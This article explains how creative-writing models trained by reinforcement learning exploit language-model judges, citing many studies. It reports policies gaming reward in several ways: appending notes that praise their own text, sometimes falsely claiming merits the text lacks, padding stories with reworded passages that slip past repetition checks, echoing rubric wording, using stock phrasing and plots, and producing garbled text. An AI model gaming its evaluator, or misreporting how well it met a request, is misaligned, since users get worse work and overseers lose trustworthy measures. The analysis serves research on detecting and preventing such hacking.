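# How Writing Models Exploit Language-Model Judges in Creative Writing Training

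## How is a writing model trained against a judge?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They learn most of what they know about language in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further for particular jobs, such as writing fiction. To improve a model's stories, developers need to give the training program some measure of which ones are better.

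Writing models are mostly trained with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example texts, so it is limited by the good examples that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own stories, each story gets a score, and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each text it writes during training a rollout. For fiction, the scores usually come from a second model, called the judge. The policy therefore gets better at whatever raises the judge's score, and whether that makes its writing better depends on the judge.

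### Why fiction has no answer key

Scoring is trivial in mathematics. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Alibaba, defines the reward as +1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 otherwise. Code is nearly as easy to score, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. The paper describes a spectrum that runs from such tasks, through questions with looser answers, to creative writing, which has no reference answer.

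Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, makes the same point with two short poems, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Both are about an optimistic goldfish, but no program can determine which is better.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites older psychology findings that expert readers agree closely with one another when they rank prose and poetry. This suggests that quality can be measured to some extent, even if nobody can write it down as a rule. But it is hard to collect enough human judgments for training, because every rollout needs a verdict and a run may have a hundred thousand rollouts. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent.

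### What kinds of judge are there?

The oldest kind in common use is the reward model, which reads a text and returns a single number. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the model gives story A the score r_A and story B the score r_B, then

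P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point lower.

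The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same, as Lambert notes. A score of 8.5 from such a model therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, not as 8.5 out of 10. The score is whatever quantity best predicts which text people picked, and the formula has no term for quality.

A developer can also skip the preference data and prompt an existing language model to grade the story. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained a small open model with 9 billion parameters this way, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge at each training step. The whole run cost just under $500, including about $60 for judging. The judge used a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. It scored each story on six merits, such as voice and character depth, and on ten faults, which lowered the total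 score.

Other judges compare two texts directly. The one that Jia and colleagues built reads a pair of responses, writes out principles suited to the task, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, each story is compared with one picked at random from the policy's current batch, and earns +1 for beating it and −1 otherwise. The order in which a judge sees the texts can also affect its scores. When the team collected sample verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing every pair in both orders, the story shown first got the higher score about 60% of the time, rather than the half expected without order bias.

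A judge that writes its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first, is called a generative reward model. The usual argument for the reasoning is that a score alone doesn't explain why one story beat another. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) makes this argument for storytelling, and holds that a judge's stated reasons give training a richer signal. That is plausible, but reasoning first was less accurate when Fein and colleagues trained generative judges to predict readers' choices between stories. The version that named a winner outright agreed with readers about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the version that reasoned first.

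### Where does the judge's taste come from?

A trained judge's preferences come from the labels in its training data. LitBench, for example, uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same premise and labelled the one with more votes as the winner.

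They dropped stories that had fewer than ten votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, as well as pairs whose vote counts were within 25% of each other. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later than the loser, since earlier posts have longer to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until wins were balanced between longer and shorter stories. That left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

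Pruning the data made the judges more accurate. A small judge trained on a far larger set without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy. Another, trained on a million pairs without the length balancing, reached only 70% and picked the longer story most of the time. On the pruned data, the best reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reached 78%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models that were only prompted scored between 56% and 60%.

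The 78% figure measures agreement with Reddit votes, so the label reflects popularity on one forum, with no input from editors or writing teachers. Fein and colleagues note that votes also depend on humour, the hour of posting, social dynamics and the author's existing reputation. When they read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. A quieter story that an expert would have ranked first can therefore be recorded as the loser.

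A second gap may matter more for training. LitBench's judge learned from stories by people, but when it is used to train a writing model, it reads only stories by that model. To test whether its preferences carry over, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, let the judge pick the best and the worst, and showed both to 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the story the judge had ranked best 56.4% of the time. The team counts this as validation, but it is a thin margin over chance when the top story of 64 is compared with the bottom one. The same judge also did poorly on five outside benchmarks, most of whose texts are edited drafts of machine writing. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, where guessing gives 50%, and 67% on the fifth. Comparing edits is a different task from comparing stories, so these scores don't prove that the judge is bad at comparing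 stories, but they do suggest that its preferences don't carry over well to other kinds of text.

### One training step with numbers

Most of this work trains the writing model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and researchers have since applied it to fiction. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts and the judge scores them all. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each text's score to get that text's advantage.

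Suppose the group has four stories about a lighthouse keeper. Three contain only the story. The fourth adds a paragraph to the reader about how vivid the imagery was and how fully the piece met the request. The four scores average 7.0.

| Story | Judge's score | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | −1.0 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
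| 4, with the note | 8.5 | +1.5 | +1.60 |

The last column uses the original formula from *DeepSeekMath*, which also divides by the spread of the group's scores (here 0.94). Some later work omits the division, but this doesn't change the signs or the ranking.

Next the program changes the policy's weights. For every token in every story it works out which change would make that token more likely in that position, then multiplies the change by the advantage:

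change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log P(token | everything before it)

A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Story 3 has an advantage of zero, so it has no effect. The judge gives one score per story, so every token in a story gets the same advantage. In story 4, the opening sentence, the keeper's name, the dialogue and the closing note all get +1.5, even if only the dialogue or only the note raised the score.

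Suppose the judge would have given story 4 only 7.0 without the note. The group average would then have been 6.625, and stories 3 and 4 would each have had an advantage of +0.375. In that case, adding the note quadrupled story 4's advantage and reduced the advantage of story 3, which was equally good, to zero.

Chance effects in a single step like this tend to average out over many groups. If such notes turn up as often in weak stories as in strong ones, the pushes roughly cancel. If a note reliably raises the score, the pushes add up, the policy writes more notes, and later groups contain more of them to reinforce. Once every story in a group ends with a note, the note no longer gives any story an advantage, but training doesn't remove it either, because the first story without one would score below the group's average.

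Real training runs produce more stories than anyone reads. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on LitBench's prompts, with LitBench's reward model as the judge. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of 102,400 stories.

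Developers try to restrain how much training changes the model. GRPO caps how much a token can add to the training objective by becoming more likely within one update. Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and apply a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the copy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The penalty depends only on the size of the change, so a shift towards better dialogue is penalised as much as an equally large shift towards self-praise.

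### What counts as reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without improving, or while harming, the quality that the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require intent or awareness that a judge exists. In the lighthouse example, the policy only has to produce a note once by chance and get a higher score for it.

Some researchers define reward hacking more narrowly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues under which hacking occurs only when optimising the imperfect reward makes the true reward strictly worse. Under that definition, a policy that adds a harmless note to every story and otherwise writes as before has not hacked the reward. The broader sense seems more useful for fiction, because a training run that only teaches the model to append notes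 has failed even if the stories themselves are no worse.

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, underlies both definitions. Wang and colleagues explain why it applies to learned judges in particular. Early in training, high scores go along with quality because the policy's texts still resemble those the judge learned from. Hard optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where the score follows surface features that used to accompany good writing.

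Showing that this has happened requires a second judge. The judge that supplies the training reward is the proxy, and the separate judge that checks the result is the reference judge. Papers often call the reference judge "gold", a usage that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They studied general instruction-following, not fiction, and human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. So they used one large reward model in place of humans, had it label 100,000 pairs of texts, and trained smaller proxies on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point. The term "gold" somewhat overstates the judge's reliability, since it was itself a reward model.

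The fiction experiments also used one judge for training and another for evaluation. Baldo and colleagues trained on LitBench's reward model and checked the writing model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public benchmark graded by a language model. They treated a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of hacking, and their run without safeguards showed this pattern. Rajendhran and colleagues trained on Gemini 3 Flash's scores and had GPT-5.4 grade the finished model. They also ran a blinded comparison in which human readers preferred the finished model to the one it was trained from.

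The human readers are a more valuable check than the reference judge, which can expose a hack only where it scores differently from the proxy. If both judges give extra points for the note at the end of story 4, both scores rise and the writing appears to be improving.

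## What do writing models learn to do to raise their score?

In real training, writing models at Alibaba learned to end their texts by explaining how good the texts were, like the closing note in the lighthouse example. Published reports of training runs describe many other tricks, most of which fall into six kinds.

| Kind | What the policy writes | What a judge could mistake it for | Where a reader would notice it |
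|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Notes on the merits of its own text | Proof of those merits | In one text |
| Padding | Extra scenes, epilogues, reworded repetition | Depth or thoroughness | In one text |
| Echoing | Words from the prompt or the scoring criteria | Relevance | In one text if crude, otherwise across several |
| Stock phrasing | The same openings and "sophisticated" words | Polish | Mostly across many texts |
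| Stock plotting | The same twists, conversions and vast stakes | Ambition or emotional payoff | Mostly across many texts |
| Broken text | Garbled words and stray characters | Nothing obvious | In one sentence |

### Self-justification

Jia and colleagues trained two writing models from the pretrained model Qwen3-32B-Base, one with a conventional reward model and the other with their judge that compares two texts. The two runs also used different training algorithms. On an internal creative writing test, the team measured the average length of responses, and of the redundant explanation in them, for both models and for an in-house model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

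| Model | Response length | Explanation length | Explanation as share of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained on pairwise verdicts | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The paper gives no unit for these lengths. Its data are mainly Chinese, so the figures are probably characters or tokens rather than words. The totals seem to include the explanations. If they do, the explanations account for about 60% of the difference in length between the first two models, and longer writing accounts for the rest.

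Sample outputs from a second pair of runs, which started from the supervised model, illustrate these explanations. One user asked for the text of a farewell card to a cat of fifteen years. The model trained on the conventional reward model wrote four cards and listed points about their design, including that stressing "15 years" deepens the emotion. The model trained on pairwise verdicts wrote one card and also added five points about its merits.

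Another user asked for a photo caption as a subtle tribute to the film *Roman Holiday*. The first model's output included a note that one caption avoids the film's title, but the phrase quoted from that caption is the film's Chinese title. Jia and colleagues report that models commonly append long explanations of how well they have met the request, even when they haven't. A judge that relies on such a note without checking it against the text awards points for a merit the text lacks.

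These samples are everyday copywriting, but a note like this would stand out at least as much after a story. A reader would spot it the first time and could delete it, while padding inside a story is much harder to remove.

### Padding

Some reward designs practically ask for padding. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, to write texts of up to several thousand words, including fiction. They combined three rewards with equal weight:

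- The length reward used another model's estimate of how long the answer to each request should be. A text within the estimated range got 1, and a shorter text got its length divided by the bottom of the range.
- The writing reward came from a reward model, built on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, that had learned from people's preferences.
- The format reward checked the structure of the output and penalised repetition.

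They also trained without a KL penalty on drift from the original model.

When a request calls for 3,000 words, a story of 2,700 to 3,300 words gets the full length reward of 1. A tight 1,500-word draft would get 0.56, and padding it to 2,700 words would raise that to 1, whatever the padding contained. The policy sometimes added length with slightly altered versions of passages it had already written. This got past the repetition checks, which looked for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences. For example, "The lamp turned slowly over the black water" can return as "Over black water, the lamp made its slow turn" without repeating any four-word sequence. A judge could rate the result as thorough, but a person reading the whole story would probably find it repetitive.

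The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. Its stronger repetition checks reduced the problem but did not end it. The same training run can still produce both exploits and real improvement. Human annotators preferred the finished model's texts to those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, both much larger models.

Developers now guard against the crudest padding in advance. Rajendhran and colleagues subtracted points for repeated four-word sequences, duplicate lines and nearly blank outputs. They also penalised stories that fell too far from their target length. A story with a 2,000-word target lost no points for length if it ran between 1,650 and 2,600 words. These checks are easy to compute, but they catch only literal repetition, so a reworded passage like the one about the lamp would get through.

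Models also learn to pad their stories when no reward refers to length. Baldo and colleagues had a language model review their policy's stories every five training steps and describe bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The reviewing model repeatedly reported excessive length. Some stories ran well past 2,000 words by adding new villains and confrontations that repeated the same beat. Others continued past their natural ending with time-skips, or with paragraphs of sentimental reflection that ended by poetically restating the theme.

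This is surprising because LitBench balanced its data for length. But it also capped length at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the padded stories were probably longer than any the judge had trained on. Balancing the data within that range couldn't train the judge to score longer stories.

In dialogue, padding can also be a way of guessing. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The same model was also the judge. It compared each predicted line with the one a person had written and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

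The policy learned to write implausibly long turns, ask needless questions and offer several possible replies in parentheses. A reader would notice the multiple replies from a single example. The more a line contains, the more likely some of it is to match the real one, so the judge could score coverage as accuracy. The four cat cards may have worked similarly, since one of four attempts is more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

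The judge's score rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy reasoned before replying, and to about 1.4 when it didn't. By every other measure the policy got worse:

| Model | Average log-probability of the real lines | Share of blind comparisons won against the real lines |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on the judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

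A lower log-probability means the model assigned a lower probability to what people really said. Two annotators made the comparisons on 100 conversations, so the percentages are rough, but a score of zero leaves little doubt.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but the policy then found others. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model that the team had left out of training because of its cost, though the paper doesn't report how much less.

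### Echoing

The dialogue policy also repeated details from the conversation that both speakers already knew, and sometimes copied recent lines word for word. A judge that checks for similar meaning could score this repetition as relevant, since a repeated line is always on topic.

In fiction, Baldo and colleagues found a milder form, in which stories repeated a phrase from the prompt as a refrain. This can be good craft, since returning to the opening line with a new meaning often makes a strong ending. A reader might admire the effect in one of the policy's stories but would recognise a formula by the fifth. When the judge uses a written rubric, the policy can also echo the wording of the criteria.

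### Stock phrasing

Two of the exploits in LongWriter-Zero concern wording. The policy sometimes began with a formula such as "Early morning..." because such openings reliably scored well. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding words where the meaning didn't call for them, since the reward model had a mild bias towards those words. Wu and colleagues think the openings made texts seem more coherent and the vocabulary made them seem more expert, without adding substance.

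One of the stories that the paper uses to showcase the finished model is full of similes but contradicts itself. It is a ghost story of about 400 words: the house is like a lung holding its breath, the fridge hums like a giant insect and silence falls like a guillotine. In the first paragraph the narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother, but in the second, the mother died giving birth to the narrator. Wu and colleagues don't present this as reward hacking, and language models make such mistakes even without reinforcement learning. But a judge that gave points for the similes and missed the contradiction would train the model to write more stories like this one.

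The best figures on stock openings come from outside fiction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on chat models trained with a lie detector as part of the oversight. Nearly all replies from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". Many of these replies were truthful, so the formula seems to have earned a high reward regardless of what followed it. Llama models in the same experiments had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly". Baldo and colleagues also trained a counselling model, and the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

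Baldo and colleagues point out that beginning with "Okay" does not make any single reply worse. The harm comes from repetition across replies, which a judge cannot detect when it scores one text at a time. It gives an "Early morning" opening the same score whether one story in a hundred begins that way or ninety do. A person who reads only one story cannot detect the repetition either, but someone who reads twenty in a row will notice it. This kind of exploit can therefore survive a human check that shows each reader only a text or two.

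### Stock plotting

The list from Baldo and colleagues' fiction run goes well beyond wording. Several of its entries describe events:

- An opponent or sceptic hears a short speech and adopts the hero's view on the spot, often in tears.
- The stakes grow until they are planetary or cosmic. In one story, a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that keeps a continent from destruction.
- A character carries guilt for a harmful act, until someone arrives to explain that the act secretly saved many lives.
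- The hero builds a worldwide movement over several decades, and the story becomes a list of its milestones.
- Characters trade lines that sound profound but contradict each other or say nothing.

A judge could mistake vast stakes for ambition and a sudden conversion for a moving climax. The late revelations also fit the preference for twists in this judge's Reddit data, which the policy seems to have learned and exaggerated. The run without penalties went further, and by the end almost every story had the same theme.

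These may not all be faults. GLM 5.2, the language model that compiled the list, had instructions to look for flaws that the reward model was rewarding, so the list depends on what that model classed as a flaw. It could list a habit after finding it in stories for only two of the 16 prompts in a sample. The list includes documents embedded in the narrative, for instance, but *Dracula* is made up almost entirely of such documents. Most of these plots would be acceptable in a single story that set them up. They look like exploits because the policy used them for premises that didn't call for them.

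The entries appeared between training step 10, when pseudo-profound dialogue was added, and step 180, when chains of revelations were added. The system could add only one entry at a time, so their order also doesn't reliably show which habit the policy learned first.

### Broken text

Some policies end up producing plainly bad text. By step 15, the list from Baldo and colleagues' fiction run included stray Chinese characters and malformed words in the middle of English sentences. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw similar problems in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction for a judge with a fixed rubric. The policy repeated word sequences more often and inserted non-English tokens into some stories. Its training reward rose steadily to near the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

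When Jia and colleagues trained a writing model with the conventional reward model, some of its responses became largely unreadable. WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a small language model as its judge, still gave the writing model 8.87 out of 10, the highest score in the comparison. The team's own evaluation model scored it 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the version trained on pairwise verdicts.

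Broken text does not obviously resemble any quality a judge would reward. It may be so unlike the judge's training data that its score is close to arbitrary. Or the garbled words may not have raised the score at all, since training makes everything in a high-scoring story more likely, including a stray character. A better judge would fix the first problem but might only partly fix the second. Broken text is the easiest kind of failure to catch, because any reader can spot it from a single sentence.

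### Why do different runs find different exploits?

A policy can only learn to exploit the weaknesses in a judge that it runs into. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea in mathematics, where a judge compares an answer with the correct one. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model wrote it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it, both of which they could measure before training, and called the product the pattern's exposure.

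Suppose a policy uses one pattern in 1% of its answers, and the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time. The policy uses a second pattern in 5% of its answers, and the judge wrongly accepts that one 40% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the first pattern earns about 9 undeserved rewards and the second about 20, so the second should spread first, even though the judge is much more vulnerable to the first.

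In all 12 of the main runs in which an exploit took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of those runs. The small model almost never wrote these patterns unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned it beforehand to produce them, which also let them vary how common each pattern was.

The formula applies only loosely to fiction, because story judges give scores on a scale rather than simply accepting or rejecting, but it does fit the catalogue of exploits. Jia and colleagues' supervised model was already writing self-justifications before any reinforcement learning, so a policy that starts from it produces them from the outset. Language models also write twists, epilogues and weather-and-morning openings without encouragement. Two teams that use the same judge could therefore see different exploits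 if they start from different models.

In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and in each case the judge accepted it more often. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, they score little above the group's average, and a rarer exploit with a higher success rate scores further above it.

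## Why do judges reward these features?

Reinforcement learning amplifies preferences that the judge already has. Researchers can measure those preferences before any policy trains against them, by giving the judge pairs of texts and recording its choices. A judge's liking for a feature can come from at least three places:

- **Human labels.** The people who labelled the training data liked the feature, and the judge learned this from them.
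- **Surface clues.** The feature tends to accompany good writing in ordinary text, so the judge learned to give points for it even where the quality is missing.
- **Unfamiliar text.** The text is so unlike the judge's training data that nothing in the data settled what its score should be.

One exploit can draw on all three causes, but each cause needs a different fix. For example, collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove a preference that the labellers really have.

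### Changing one feature at a time

In ordinary data, a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too, such as containing more information. A judge that picks longer answers may be responding to the information rather than the length. To separate such effects, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy, which here means flattering the user or agreeing too readily.

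GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer, so both versions they read could contain the small, unrequested changes that models tend to make when rewriting. In the jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

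The team tested seven judges on about 100 pairs per feature. Four were open reward models, all trained on the same preference data. The other three were prompted models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The gap for jargon was about as wide, with the reward models choosing the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. Structure was a smaller problem. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

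Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The vagueness figure needs some caution because three members of the team, who knew what the study was testing, did the judging. They did so because the questions were mostly about language-technology research. The prompted models were especially likely to prefer flattery, choosing the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

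These texts are all an assistant's answers to questions, so the percentages don't carry over to fiction. Bulleted lists, for example, rarely suit a story. But length, jargon and vagueness resemble exploits from the fiction runs: padding, needlessly sophisticated words, and dialogue that sounds profound but means nothing.

### Preferences learned from people

Judges reward structure because people favored it in the data used to train the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from that data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

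Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data contain a much more general bias of this kind. They call it typicality bias, the tendency of people who label data to favour familiar text. The idea draws on older findings in psychology that people come to like what they have met often and tend to judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better.

To measure familiarity, the team used base models, which have been through pretraining only. A base model gives a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The proposed formula for the reward is

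reward = true quality + α × log P(response under the base model) + noise

If α is zero, familiarity earns nothing. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

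This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence that predictability is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The evidence again comes from assistant answers, and stories can't be compared in the same way because they can't be matched on correctness.

The theory nevertheless has its largest consequences in creative writing, where many different responses can be about equally good. Zhang and colleagues worked out what the ideal result of training would be if the policy maximised this reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. Among equally good responses, it is

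P(response under the trained policy) ∝ P(response under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a story has three equally good endings, and the base model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α and β are equal, then γ is 2. If the developer then cuts the KL penalty, β, to a quarter of its value, γ rises to 5.

| Ending | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters reconcile | 60% | 78% | 97% |
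| They part for good | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| One was never there | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

The reconciliation was no better than the other endings, but the policy now writes almost nothing else. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. It could explain some of the stock openings and plots in trained policies' stories, since a judge with a slight preference for the familiar will consistently choose the more familiar of two equally good stories.

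The judge in this example copied its labels correctly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes from Zhang and colleagues' work that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias. The paper also found that models don't always become less varied. After supervised fine-tuning, some were more varied than the texts they were meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. This doesn't contradict the theory about preference data, because supervised fine-tuning involves no judge.

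Some stock plots may come directly from the training data rather than from a general taste for the familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurrent pattern in machine-written fiction, involving lighthouses and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A model that has imitated thousands of such stories can repeat them even if no judge rewards it for doing so.

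Labels also contain ordinary mistakes. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that crowdworkers had trouble picking out the poor texts in a set of longer free-form answers. Model judges also had trouble, though they did better overall. If labellers often miss weak writing, a judge trained on their choices gets little information about what makes it weak.

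### Clues that usually accompany good writing

A judge can also learn a preference that people don't share, even when it learns from people's choices. In the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where the answers were otherwise similar, people chose the one with jargon only 20.9% of the time.

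Different people made the two sets of choices, which could explain some of the gap. The team suggests that a feature stands out more when isolated than in ordinary answers, where it is mixed with others. For example, technical answers often come from knowledgeable sources, so people may have chosen them for the knowledge, despite the terminology. The label records only which answer people chose, so a reward model can learn to reward the terminology itself.

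The correlations fit this account. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The models had amplified slight biases in their training data into a moderate preference for features that people, if anything, mildly disliked.

The same thing could easily happen with fiction. If the winning stories in a dataset have a richer vocabulary on average, a judge can learn to reward rich vocabulary even where the words don't fit. The mild bias towards sophisticated words in Wu and colleagues' reward model may have arisen this way.

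The judge learned from data to treat the feature as a sign of a better answer, so Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with more data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, leaving the winner unchanged. Then they trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

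| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. With so few pairs per feature, only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The team also tried a single repair for length, jargon and vagueness together. After it, the reward models chose jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate. They chose longer answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still well above the human rate.

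The team attributes the two increases to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models' preference for structure was about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was somewhat weaker, so the counterexamples pushed them too far against both features. The method itself carries this risk because the text with the feature loses in every added pair, which trains the judge to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. A fiction judge repaired this way might mark down ornate language even when a writer uses it well. Somebody also has to identify each feature before it can be repaired, and a policy can find features that nobody has thought of.

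A developer using a prompted judge can attempt a similar correction in the prompt. *Frankentext* (2025), a project on stitching random text fragments into long narratives, used Claude to grade stories, with an instruction to penalise "polished, ornamental, or overly literary prose". That someone thought this instruction necessary suggests that the judge favours such prose by default. But the prompt also includes an instruction to prefer striking expression even if it is fragmented or unusual, which could lead Claude to reward prose that is merely strange.

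### Text unlike anything in the training data

A judge scores any text it receives, including kinds of text that no labeller saw. Suppose the winning stories in a reward model's training data tended to have more vivid imagery, but none of the stories consisted of imagery alone. Then the labels would not show how much imagery is too much. The judge might keep giving higher scores for more imagery, or its scores for such stories might be close to arbitrary.

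Even arbitrary scores cause problems in training. Suppose a judge overrates half of all strange texts and underrates the other half. The errors cancel out in an average over a test set, but not when a policy is trained on the scores, because training reinforces the strange texts that the judge overrated and suppresses the rest.

Typicality bias can't explain a high score for strange text, since strange text is improbable under a base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting their argument to meaningful responses, reasoning that a well-trained policy is unlikely to produce nonsense. But some fiction policies ended up writing garbled text, and at least one family of leading models appears to rate a certain kind of nonsense highly.

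Christoph Heilig, a theologian at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short passages out of 10 for literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes the tests. Heilig started with three short, very plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera.

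He then made the passage more and more far-fetched with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One began, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum."

The models consistently rated nonsense like this higher. Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. Turning on the models' reasoning didn't remove it. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

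AFP's report gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the effect is or whether the ratings rose steadily as the text became less meaningful. The starting passage is also deliberately flat, and a critic might give three bare sentences a low mark too. A better test would compare the nonsense with equally ornate prose that makes sense. If the models rated the two alike, their scores would reflect the vocabulary and not the meaning.

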